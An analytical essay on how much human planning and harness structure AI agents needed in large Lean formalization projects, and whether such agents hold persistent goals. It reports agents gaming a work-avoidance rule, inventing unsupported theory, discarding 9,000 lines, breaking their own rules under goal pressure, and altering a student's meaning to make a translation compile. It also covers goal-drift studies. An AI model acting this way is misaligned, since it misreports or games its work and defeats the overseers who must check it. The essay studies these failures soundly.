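A workshop in December 2025 shows how people divided up the work. Monticone (2025), in *Projects*, opened a discussion thread for the sphere packing group, and Hariharan posted the first objective there, a single proposition. He proposed to state one lemma it relied on and leave its proof as `sorry`. By midnight another participant had corrected some definitions and begun the first identity. Choosing that proposition and postponing that lemma required an understanding of what the whole proof still needed.

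Gauss proved everything that remained in five days, which took the code to about 80,000 lines, and a later pass cut it to 60,000. The hardest missing piece was the proof that the Fourier transform acts on *a* and *b* as claimed. It requires moving a path that touches the real line, where the functions under the integral are undefined. When Hariharan (2026), in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, invited questions about the result, Thomas Browning immediately asked what had happened to "the annoyingly shaped contour", having noticed that whole folders had replaced the human-written files for that step.

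Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms that the sphere packing theorem does not strictly need, but that the blueprint had mentioned as a natural corollary of the surrounding work. An agent that chose only tasks the theorem required would probably have left it out, so this is a small sign that Gauss was following the human plan.

### Credit and notice

Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* describes a collaboration that began in November 2025 and grew more ambitious. The company reports that the human team had expected the eight-dimensional case to take six more months.

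In a history of the project on the Lean community site, team members recall meeting Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. and learning that Gauss had filled 30 `sorry` placeholders. One was a version of a contour integral they had been stuck on for months. Gauss's contributions began to arrive, though the company did not submit everything it had proved. Then the company's messages stopped for more than two months. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team did not know whether the company was still working on the problem. He and his colleagues had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of it.

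Poiroux explained that a very small company could not improve its system and work on the project at once, so it chose to improve the system. It later used the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and the complete result surprised everyone. He conceded that the company had not fully considered the consequences, and that outsiders might have thought it was deliberately hiding its progress.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, credits Gauss's success to "almost two years of creative work, scaffolding, and planning by the human participants". He writes that the project's leaders had welcomed AI contributions and revised them to their own standard, but feared that nobody would have a reason to do this revising if a company claimed the finished theorem.

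Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand its proof better and to leave behind code that others could read and build on. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss often repeated a local pattern where a person would have factored out a reusable lemma. Gauss also proved that 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of results already in Mathlib. They found the code easier to generate than to clean up. The blueprint listed the statements the theorem needed, but such a list could not express the goal of readable code, and Gauss delivered the theorem without meeting that goal.

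### Dimension 24 from the published paper

The second sphere packing proof is much harder to credit to a human plan. Viazovska and four collaborators had settled dimension 24 shortly after dimension 8, using similar methods. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss formalized their result in two weeks, with the original paper as its only input, and searched the literature on its own when necessary. If so, people chose the target, supplied the proof and built the harness. Gauss would have broken the proof into smaller steps itself, work that had occupied the human team for two years in dimension 8.

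Gauss had earlier work to build on, however. The human team had already defined a packing, its density and the best possible density for any number of dimensions, and the Cohn–Elkies bound also holds in every dimension. Gauss had also just finished the eight-dimensional proof, which uses many of the same kinds of modular forms as the new one. Math, Inc. gives the size of the whole development, from 70,000 lines to about 200,000, but does not say how much of the older code the new proof uses.

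Sources also disagree on the line count for dimension 24. Poiroux put it at around 120,000 lines. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives over 200,000 for dimension 24 alone, but that appears to be the company's total for both proofs. The code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss refactored it.

The account of Gauss's two-week project is some of the best evidence that humans don't always supply the plan, but it comes almost entirely from the company that sells Gauss. Although the code is public and others have verified it, readers can't tell from it how often someone at the company stepped in or who wrote the final statement.

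### The human share of the Fermat proof

The human contributions are easier to list for Fermat's Last Theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, came up with the idea to see how far Claude could get. The agents had the published account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and the opening of Buzzard's blueprint as sources.

The finished proof has 60,474 files, and 106 of them, less than 0.2%, were adapted from human projects. That share understates their value a little, because Claude's own assessment, in Anthropic's account of the run, is that they contributed to the Taylor–Wiles argument, one of the deepest parts of the proof.

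People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and none of the decomposition. Peng occasionally set priorities during the run. Besides his request to hurry Mazur's theorem, Anthropic quotes one other instruction, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A Jacobian is a geometric object attached to a curve, and Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both use Jacobians of modular curves. Schemes are the general spaces of modern algebraic geometry. The instruction prioritized one construction among many, which is a small amount of planning. "Sounds" suggests that Peng was responding to something the agents had already proposed, but Anthropic does not give the context.

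People also offered encouragement, which Anthropic mentions but doesn't quote. On Day 6, a human reviewer remarked that the agents' route to Mazur's result was unusual. The announcement leaves this remark out and describes Peng's high-level instructions as the only human mathematical input. The omission matters little, because the agents had already finished that part and the remark led to no reported change.

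The harness was probably the largest human contribution, since the run succeeded only after Anthropic's staff moved the agents to Prove2Me. DAPLab names Peng, who set the priorities, as one of the four people who built the platform, which showed the agents what was left to prove. Other projects can now reuse it. Anthropic researchers later ran agents on three personal Claude subscriptions. Working together only through Prove2Me, the agents took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

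"Largely autonomously" is therefore a fair description of the eleven days, if Anthropic's account is complete. The phrase doesn't cover the work people did beforehand, including a failed first design and a proof that mathematicians didn't find until 1995.

The one-line statement matters most for the question of goals. Posted statements on Prove2Me are fixed, so no agent could make the theorem easier. An agent that lost track of the target could look it up, so nobody had to remember it for them. This works only when a person can state the goal correctly in Lean at the start.

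### Agents that proved a different theorem

In two academic projects from the summer of 2026, the target was harder to specify. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had agents formalize a theorem about matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe a chain of quantum particles. The description assigns a matrix to each state that a particle can be in. Multiplying the matrices in order and adding up the diagonal entries of the product (its trace) gives the number attached to a configuration of the chain.

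Different matrices can describe the same chain. Replacing every matrix *A* with *XAX*⁻¹, for some fixed invertible matrix *X*, gives the same numbers, because each *X*⁻¹ inside the product cancels the *X* next to it and the outer pair does not affect the trace. The theorem is the converse, which is much harder to prove. If two sets of matrices in a certain standard form give the same numbers for chains of every length, some *X* must turn one set into the other.

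Lu and colleagues first asked the agents for a proof without giving them any literature. The agents proved a special case by an unusual route through abstract algebra, because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed. They could not prove the general case, even with a review article. The agents found a complete strategy only after the team supplied the source files of the original papers.

The agents wrote all the Lean and the 150-page blueprint. The human supervisor read the blueprint in six rounds, with help from reviewing agents, and each round turned up between 10 and 30 issues. The issue that caused the most work came from an early round, in which the agents had assumed that the matrices met two normalization conditions at the same time. Either condition can be arranged, but in general not both. The theorem was correct and Lean accepted it, but it covered only a small class of cases,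 and many later lemmas depended on the extra assumption.

In another case, the agents compared chains only in the limit of infinite length, although the theorem covers every finite length. They could not fix this themselves because the error was in a definition, and they kept working on the proof instead.

The supervisor pointed out which statements were wrong and left the repairs to the agents, who made them "somewhat reluctantly". Lu and colleagues call this division of labour strategic and tactical, with people deciding whether a theorem is the intended one and agents deciding how to prove it. After each correction, notes in a shared memory passed the right convention on to later sessions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now making sure the agents formalize the intended mathematics.

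These agents replanned after obstacles and their lemmas fitted together, which are two signs of a persistent goal. But they were building a narrower theorem than the one people had asked for. The supervisor kept track of the intended goal and had to give it to them again, which fits the second reading better than anything in the Fermat run does.

The project described in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) needed far more human work. It turned a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3. People converted the book's diagrams to text and marked assumptions that the book makes only in passing. Experts spent about six person-months on the project, raised more than 600 issues, and themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

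One example concerns a rule for proving that something is true of every *x*. The rule allows this conclusion after a proof for a variable *y*, as long as the assumptions do not mention *y*. Without that condition, one could assume that *y* is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the definition without it. Much later, an agent kept failing to prove a theorem that used the rule and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A person traced the problem to the missing condition.

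Agents that inherited a false statement often built workarounds on top of it, and people then had to undo the whole chain. A workaround makes sense for an agent trying to finish the current file, whereas an agent trying to formalize the book correctly would have had reason to suspect the definition. The behaviour suggests short-term goals, though a weaker model with a long-term goal might also have failed to find the fault.

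The reported success rate is unclear. Feng and colleagues state that they proved 86% of the theorems and lemmas, but they count 81 of 145, or 56%, as fully checked.

### Why people still read the statements

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a small example of how such errors get past Lean, based on the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For the numbers from 0 to 1, a correct version and a worthless one look like this:

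```lean
theorem has_max (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem no_content (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
    ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  exact ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩
```

The first theorem states that some point *x* has a value at least as large as the value at every other point. The second reverses the order of the quantifiers, so each *y* may have its own *x*. Choosing *x* = *y* proves it immediately, even for discontinuous functions. A prover that works on whatever it can prove will finish the second theorem first.

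How often this happens depends on who does the translating. The 43% figure comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which used a small model (7 billion parameters) to translate proposed answers to mathematics benchmark questions into Lean. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the questions, and a manual check found that about 43% of those proofs were faithful. The others proved something true but irrelevant, or that a quantity equals itself. Nobody corrected the statements before the proofs began, and the questions were short and separate, so the figure is a poor guide to the failure rate of a reviewed project.

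Newer models translate more accurately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an automatic test for questions with exactly one right answer. If Lean proves two different answers under the same translation, the translation must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of 626 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate may be higher, because the test misses bad translations that allow only one answer or that the provers can't settle.

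Requiring a translation to compile can itself make it unfaithful. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had forgotten to transpose a matrix, so the sizes did not match and the Lean version would not compile. The system revised its translation until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

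Prove2Me asks people to audit only the final theorem and its definitions, so the reading stays short however long the proof is. Fermat's Last Theorem is one line about whole numbers and powers. The sphere packing theorem depends on about eight definitions written for the project, and a mistake in one could make the theorem trivial. In Lean, the theorem equates the best possible density in dimension 8 with the density of one particular packing, and doesn't mention π⁴/384. The definition of density divides the volume that the spheres fill inside a large ball by the volume of that ball. If somebody had divided by the volume of all space, which is infinite, Lean would have made every density 0, and the proof would have been valid but shown only that 0 = 0.

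This way of auditing makes a proof's intermediate results harder to reuse. The Fermat project contains results named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but they are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The logic textbook project could not use this shortcut because its purpose was to provide a benchmark with a faithful version of every item, so every definition needed an audit. That explains part of the gap between one line of human-written Lean and six person-months.

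### What shrank in a year

The table compares six projects on the seven items. The entries for the strong prime number theorem (PNT) summarize the supervision that Math, Inc. staff described to other Lean users.

| Item | Strong PNT, Sept 2025 | Sphere packing, dim. 8, Feb 2026 | Sphere packing, dim. 24, Feb 2026 | Logic textbook, June 2026 | Tensor networks, July 2026 | Fermat, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
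| Target | People | People | People | People | People | People |
| Source proof | Human blueprint | Human blueprint, with one step replaced | Published paper | Textbook with human annotations | Papers, after a start with none | Published account, parts of a human blueprint |
| Decomposition | People | People | Gauss | Agents, with human rewriting | Agents | Agents |
| Formal goal | People | People | Not reported | Agents, corrected by people | Agents, corrected by people | People, one line |
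| Interventions | Splitting steps, fixing statements | None reported | None reported | More than 600 issues | Six rounds of review | Priorities, encouragement |
| Faithfulness audit | Key statements, by hand | Human-written definitions | Not reported | Experts, throughout | People, with reviewing agents | Final statement, with a comparison tool |
| Harness | People | People | People | People | People | People |

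The human role shrank most in breaking proofs into smaller steps. In September 2025, a person at Math, Inc. split any step that was too big for Gauss. By August 2026, agents had written nearly 30,000 intermediate statements for the Fermat project. Human interventions in the companies' projects also shrank, from rewriting faulty statements to setting priorities.

People had as large a role in choosing targets as before. Agents still needed human mathematics to follow, though a published paper could now replace a line-by-line blueprint. The human work of designing the harness may even have increased. Lu and colleagues began with fewer kinds of agent and added a new role whenever a bottleneck recurred. This process took about six weeks.

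Human input seems to fall fastest when someone can state the goal in a few lines of Lean. When the goal is spread over many definitions, people still have to notice if the agents have changed it. A project's date doesn't fully explain how much input it needed, since the two summer projects needed more intervention than sphere packing had in February. The logic textbook used older models than the Fermat run, and it had hundreds of definitions for people to check.

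Most of these accounts come from people who built the systems, and their interests differ. A company selling an agent gains if the human share of the work looks small, while benchmark builders gain if the human checking looks thorough, because the benchmark's value depends on it. Lu and colleagues released their review reports, so others can count the corrections. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions but does not say how many he gave. Anyone can compare the public sphere packing files from before and after February 2026, but cannot see from them what people typed to the agents in between.

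## Whether agents stay on task with little outside structure

In most of the projects so far, people built a harness that kept a list of what remained to be proved. The list makes it hard to tell whether the agents had a persistent goal, because an agent without one will do much the same work as an agent with one if it is always given the next open statement. The two should start to behave differently once the list is removed.

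If a team deleted the proof graph halfway through a long project, the agents would still have the source paper, the Lean files and the compiler. If the agents are pursuing the final theorem themselves, they should slow down while they work out again what is missing, but continue working toward it. If the graph was keeping them on task, they should lose focus and prove lemmas nobody needs, repeat one another's work or stop early. If people supplied the plan, the result should depend on how much of it the agents can still read in the source.

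None of the projects in the earlier table deliberately tested whether agents stay on task with little outside structure. Some came close when a first design failed or when one person tried a very simple set-up.

### The attempts at Fermat that failed

Before the move to Prove2Me, Claude agents made several attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, but these collapsed once the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. Anthropic describes the attempts in two sentences and credits them with about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof.

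About 10.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are not boilerplate, and the failed attempts contributed 7% of those. That is roughly 700,000 lines, more than the whole formalization of the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem. Agents proving things at random would probably not have left so much that a later team could use for the same theorem. The agents could evidently do the local work, but they lost track of what the others had done and what should come next.

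The collapse fits the view that the graph produced the coherence. But agents that shared a goal could also have failed this way if they had no means of coordinating, because they would get in each other's way without knowing what the others had done. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether the agents turned to other mathematics or kept working badly on Fermat, which Anthropic does not report.

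The switch to Prove2Me gave the agents the graph, faster compilation, and a search over descriptions of existing theorems all at once. Anthropic names the model only for the successful run and does not say whether the failed attempts used the same one or how long they lasted. Chen and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the model and the harness in their own comparison either.

### A single agent on two Erdős papers

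Zhang and colleagues made a more detailed comparison between their system, LeanMarathon, and Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent they could access. They gave Aristotle the same papers and target theorems and let it run until it stopped. LeanMarathon finished both the Erdős–Graham paper and Problem 1196. Aristotle worked on the Erdős–Graham paper for 40 hours over seven turns and delivered 751 lines with two `sorry` placeholders. On Problem 1196, it ran four times over 24 hours and delivered a 24-line file whose only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof.

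Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why a single agent fails at this scale. One is goal drift, which leaves the agent with lemmas that are correct but irrelevant. An agent can also get lost among a growing number of subproblems and never return to the main one. It is also too confident when judging its own output. They compare a large proof to a Sudoku, in which every entry has to fit the whole grid, and say that a lone agent becomes short-sighted and spoils one part to repair another.

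Aristotle's results show little sign of drift. Its two gaps in the Erdős–Graham file were the hardest results in the paper, and Aristotle identified them as such in its report. An agent that had drifted would probably have left many useless lemmas, and an overconfident one would have claimed to be finished. On Problem 1196, Aristotle correctly named the missing inequality, which reduces to the same fact about the eta function that LeanMarathon's agents later proved. It also noted that Math, Inc. had already formalized the published proof, and took this as a sign that such work usually needs a dedicated team.

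Aristotle stopped even though it had identified what remained. That counts against the idea that long-running agents generally keep their goals, since a system with a strong goal of proving the theorem would presumably have kept trying. But Aristotle may have been unable to go further. The comparison is also between one company's complete system and GPT-5.5 in a different harness, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to the harness.

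### Twelve days of drift with a graph in place

The clearest case of drift that Zhang and colleagues report comes from an earlier version of LeanMarathon, which worked on the Erdős–Graham paper for about twelve days. It restarted its blueprint roughly eight times and ended with 12,910 lines, 26 placeholders and none of the four target theorems. This version already had a proof graph, the Lean checker and fixed target statements, which suggests that these alone are not enough to keep a project coherent.

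Zhang and colleagues blame two design choices. One was that the Refiner, the agent that repairs the graph, could not read the paper. When a Worker reported a blocked lemma, the Refiner could not tell whether the blueprint was wrong or the paper had a gap, so it invented supporting theory that was not in the paper. Each round moved the blueprint further from the paper. Zhang and colleagues later made two repair attempts with access to the paper and a person involved. They found that the invented theory appeared in the blueprint as the paper's own construction, but by then the errors were too extensive to fix.

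The other choice let Workers decline a statement if its proof looked likely to exceed a set number of lines. They learned to use this rule to avoid work, filing reports with complaints such as "exceeds 1000 physical lines". In the later version, a Worker may stop only for a concrete defect, such as a counterexample, and the Refiner reads the paper. That version finished in about three days, with 16 reports of blocked work instead of 137.

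The failed run shows that a graph can preserve a mistake as well as a goal. After a Refiner added an unnecessary lemma and made something else depend on it, the lemma looked like any other open task, so the software sent a Worker to prove it. Every later agent started from a plan that had already drifted. The agents needed the published argument to correct the plan, which favours the view that it came from outside them, although an AI system had found the proof of the paper's headline case.

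Zhang and colleagues call both changes necessary, but they compared only one pair of runs and made both changes at once, so either might have been enough. They also describe the check for unused lemmas as a guard against the failure that stalled the earlier version, but it is unclear whether that version already had the check.

### One agent, one prompt and a file of rules

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes the best-known long project with little outside structure. Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning at the University of Gothenburg, had a single coding agent formalize the 241 pages (39 sections) of general topology in a standard textbook by James Munkres. The agent used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and a little-known proof checker called Megalodon. No other agents reviewed its work, and no software assigned it tasks. It wrote about 130,000 lines between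 22 December and 4 January, for around $100 in subscription fees.

Whenever the agent stopped, a short script sent it the same prompt, which told it to read a file of rules and work for as long as possible. Urban estimates that this happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times over the two weeks, or once every 10 to 20 minutes on average. Some stretches of independent work lasted an hour or two. The agent kept working on one book for two weeks, but it never had to keep track of the task for long before the script prompted it again.

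The rules file, then in its fourteenth version, provided some of the structure that a harness provides in other projects. It required the agent to concentrate on the major theorems, to record the state of each of the 39 sections, and to write a summary with every backup, which the agent could reread when unsure how to continue. Fairly late in the project, Urban added a script that produced a proof graph in text form, listing every theorem, whether its proof was complete, and which results it used. Urban thinks the graph helped the agent find its way, while the record of progress by section had mixed results.

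Some of the rules exist because of particular accidents. The agent once reverted to an old backup and threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. After that, the rules required it to compare each backup's size with that of the previous one and justify any decrease.

Without direction, the agent tended to choose easy lemmas, often exercises, and could jump around endlessly looking for more. On 31 December, after considerable work on the Urysohn lemma, a central result about separating closed sets with a continuous function, it began to switch to other things. Urban told it to go back and called the lemma its "singular goal for now". The agent then tried tricks that the rules normally forbade, so he had to tell it to keep following them. It finished the 3,000-line proof by the end of the year.

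This is unusually direct evidence about recovery from distraction, and it counts against the agent. The agent left the lemma unfinished though nothing stopped it from finishing, and a person sent it back. Soares argues that a system with a strong enough goal will treat whatever stands in its way as an obstacle. The forbidden tricks show that one emphatic sentence was enough to make the agent treat its own rules that way for a while, in pursuit of a goal only a few minutes old.

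#### Twelve terms of an infinite sum

The agent did better on the Tietze extension theorem. By this theorem, a continuous function *f* on a closed part of a well-behaved space can be extended to a continuous function on the whole space. If the values of *f* lie between −1 and 1, the usual proof first builds a function on the whole space that is within 2/3 of *f* on the closed part. It then repeatedly applies the same method to the remaining error, which is at most 4/9 after the second step. After twelve terms the error can be as large as (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Any finite number of terms can leave some error, so the proof needs a theorem about infinite sums of functions.

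Tietze's theorem is in section 35 of Munkres, but some of the theory needed to prove it doesn't appear until section 43. The agent tried to move that material forward, ran into an error because of a definition that came later still, and undid the change. Meanwhile it wrote out the correction terms one by one, going from the second to the twelfth in nearly four hours as the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408. It then gave up on writing out the terms, moved the theory of uniform limits ahead of section 35 with temporary placeholders for what was missing, and built the argument properly. The finished proof has 10,369 lines.

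The agent noticed that hours of work were leading nowhere and took on a harder job that it had avoided, which an agent following a list would not have done. Urban says it reached this decision through its own reasoning. However, it had also started to leave Tietze's theorem for other things, and he had again told it to return and not to stop until the proof was complete. His account leaves it unclear whether he gave that instruction before or after the agent changed its approach.

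#### Losing the conversation and keeping the files

Urban's agent also went through two interruptions that resemble an experiment. Coding agents compress their conversation when it grows too long, and after enough compression a session cannot continue. This happened on 26 December and 2 January, and each time Urban replaced the history with a copy of the conversation from 18 December. The agent lost its record of the past eight days the first time and the past fifteen the second, but the proof, rules, and progress notes stayed on disk. It carried on, and Urban reports that the trick worked quite well.

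If a goal had been building up in the agent's conversation over those weeks, deleting most of the conversation should have disturbed it, but the files seem to have been enough to keep the agent on task. Urban evidently thought the conversation contributed something, though. He chose an old conversation over an empty one because he liked how the session behaved and did not want to lose what it had learned.

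A second project on the same textbook changed models partway through. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) report in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* that ChatGPT 5.2 worked on the book in another proof assistant, Isabelle, until 13 March. Eight days later, Claude Opus 4.6 took over the files, which still had 51 gaps, and closed all of them by 3 April. Over 24 active days, the agents proved 806 results in about 85,000 lines, none written by a person. The project used the same repeated prompt as Urban's. People occasionally gave the agents a direction or corrected them, and the file of rules was revised eight times, each time in response to a particular failure.

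In this project, one company's model stopped and another company's model finished the work, so whatever lasted the whole month was in the files and the people who kept the loop running, rather than in either model. Each model may still have had the goal of finishing the book while it was working on it.

Urban's own project took much longer than the title suggests. *Agent Hunt*, by Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, reports that it was still going in mid-February, at more than 350,000 lines. In July, Kaliszyk (2026) described it in *Formal Proof with LLMs* as finished "after a few months". Brown and colleagues also tried adding structure by putting four agents to work on the second half of the textbook in a simulated market, where agents earned tokens for proofs and could reserve a theorem for 24 hours. The four produced about 39,000 lines a day, or nearly 10,000 each, compared with 7,000 a day for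 Urban's single agent. Brown and colleagues warn that line counts are a poor measure of mathematical value, and the four agents also used newer models. On this rough measure, one agent with a repeated prompt was only somewhat slower than each agent in the market.

### Experiments that try to pull an agent off its goal

Nobody was trying to distract the agents in these projects, but in laboratory studies of goal drift, researchers distract agents deliberately and can measure the effect. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and messages that favoured a competing goal, such as emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits. None of these messages told it to change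 its goal.

The drift score compares an agent under pressure with the same agent left alone. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal when left alone, but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift. Arike and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20 runs for each condition.

Arike and colleagues found that all four models drifted from their goals to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores after 30 rounds of trading were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. With the reminder, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest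 setting. Drift increased along with the models' tendency to continue patterns already in the text, which grew as the text got longer.

Those models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven newer versions and variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

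The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had traded for 30 rounds and drifted, with that history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued to drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. LeanMarathon's failed run looks like a version of this on a much larger scale, since each new Refiner received a blueprint that earlier ones had already taken in the wrong direction.

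Menon and colleagues also tested whether an agent holds on to a goal after its instructions change. A model traded for 15 rounds with instructions to maximize profit, and then they changed its goal to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit.

Menon and colleagues suggest that models that kept pursuing their old goal after the instructions changed may not have noticed the change, though they do not rule out a deliberate choice. The behavior resembles what Soares fears, but the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had more opportunity to notice the change, switched readily. An agent that follows the pattern of its own recent actions will look persistent for as long as the pattern lasts, even after it has drifted from its task.

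The studies offer only modest evidence about how agents behave in multi-week proofs. Thirty rounds of trading is a short task, and persuasive emails are unlike the distractions in a formalization, which are mostly easy lemmas and attractive side results. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. The importance of restating the goal does carry over. Restating it helped in the laboratory, and Urban's script did it several times an hour.

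### Wrong goals and incoherence

When a long run goes wrong, the agents may have been pursuing the wrong thing, or they may not have been pursuing anything consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence.

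For example, suppose the correct answer is 10. If a model answers 14 every time, its error is all bias, as if it were aiming at 14. Now suppose five attempts give 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Their average is 14, so the squared bias is 4² = 16, and their variance is 8. The average squared error is the sum of the two, 24, and a third of it is incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became, across every task and leading model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they doubt that scale alone will remove the incoherence. If this holds for proof projects, long runs that fail should usually fail in different ways. That would weaken the idea that a run's length reveals a hidden goal, because a system with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way.

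Some failures in the formalization projects look more like bias, though. Urban's agent kept choosing easy lemmas, and LeanMarathon's Workers repeatedly used the limit on proof length to avoid hard ones. Both resemble a steady preference for work that ends quickly. But Urban's project was one long run, and measuring bias requires many runs of the same task. Hägele and colleagues' finding is also about failures, so it leaves open whether the agents had a goal in their successful runs. Even failures that vary from run to run are compatible with having a goal, since a person with a shaky hand can keep aiming at the same target and miss in a different place every time.

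### What time horizons measure

The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, a popular measure of how long AI systems can work. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and Menon and colleagues cite METR's finding that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish eight-hour tasks in far less time, so a long horizon doesn't show that the model worked for long.

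METR also cautioned in May 2026 that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The formalization projects are far longer than that. If Buzzard's five-year project took one person 2,000 hours a year, it would represent 10,000 hours of work. Claude agents finished a comparable job in eleven days by splitting it into nearly 30,000 theorems, many of which might take an expert only an hour or so. A system with a modest time horizon can complete a very large project if something divides the work well, so a project's size is weak evidence of the system's horizon, and the horizon is weak evidence of how large a project the system can complete.

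A horizon depends only on whether the model completed the task. Two models with the same horizon could behave quite differently if someone interrupted them, removed their instructions or offered them something more interesting to do.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

Chen and colleagues leave the comparison between models and harnesses to future work, but a version designed to study goals would be fairly simple. The same model would attempt the same theorem many times under four conditions, with or without the proof graph and with or without the source proof. The theorem should be too large for one context window and absent from every public library.

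LeanMarathon's run on Problem 1196 cost $189, so ten attempts in each of the four conditions would cost about $7,600 if the experimenters capped spending on attempts that were making no progress. One attempt at a project the size of Fermat would cost $300,000 at list price.

Halfway through some runs, the experimenters would also stop every agent, delete the conversations, and start new agents with the files and a neutral instruction to carry on that doesn't name the theorem. In other runs, they would try to distract the agents with an open statement that is true, interesting and within reach, but useless for proving the target theorem. They could then measure how much of the later work the final theorem depends on and how long the agents took to return to the target.

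| Change | If the agents hold the goal | If people supplied the goal and the plan | If the graph and the checker produced the coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the graph, keep the source proof | Slower progress toward the same theorem | Little change, because the agents still have the plan | Wandering and repeated work |
| Keep the graph software, remove the source proof | Slower, as agents look for their own route | Drift, or no progress | Little change |
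| Restart without naming the theorem | Agents work out the target and resume | Agents wait, or pick tasks at random | Agents resume if the graph is there |
| Plant a distraction | Agents ignore it, or return unprompted | Agents pursue it until a person objects | Agents pursue it only if it gets into the graph |
| Replace the theorem | Some work on the old theorem continues | Agents switch when people tell them to | Agents switch when the graph changes |

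Some evidence already exists for parts of the table. LeanMarathon's twelve-day failure is close to the second row and fits the view that people, or at least a published proof, supplied the plan. Urban's agent on New Year's Eve is close to the fourth row, and there too a person had to object. The failed Fermat attempts would have filled the first row if Anthropic had held the model fixed and reported what the agents did after they lost track.

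The last row is the weakest test because an assistant that wants whatever its instructions currently ask for and an assistant that wants nothing would both switch as soon as the instructions changed. Conversely, Menon and colleagues' result shows that a model may continue with the old goal only because it overlooked the change, so the experimenters would have to confirm that the agents had read the new instructions.

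Agents in the condition without a graph might also build one themselves. In Meta's textbook project, agents noted which tasks depended on which without being asked. If agents built a graph, kept it accurate and used it to choose their work, that would be better evidence of a goal than any finished proof, especially if agents without a source proof did it too. But developers train coding agents to keep notes, so the experimenters would need to check whether the same agents keep such records for a project that has no final theorem.

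## Whether persistence in formalization extends to problems with no proof to follow

### What formalization makes easy

Agents that formalize a known theorem work under unusually favorable conditions. Comparing them with the same agents, hypothetically given several months to develop a better battery, shows how much those conditions help.

A theorem doesn't change while agents are proving it, so the Fermat agents could look up the same Lean statement on the last day as on the first. But "a better battery" might mean a cheaper one in March and a safer one in May, after a fire. An agent that kept following its March instructions would then fail, so persistence would require remembering what the instructions were for and noticing when they no longer served that purpose.

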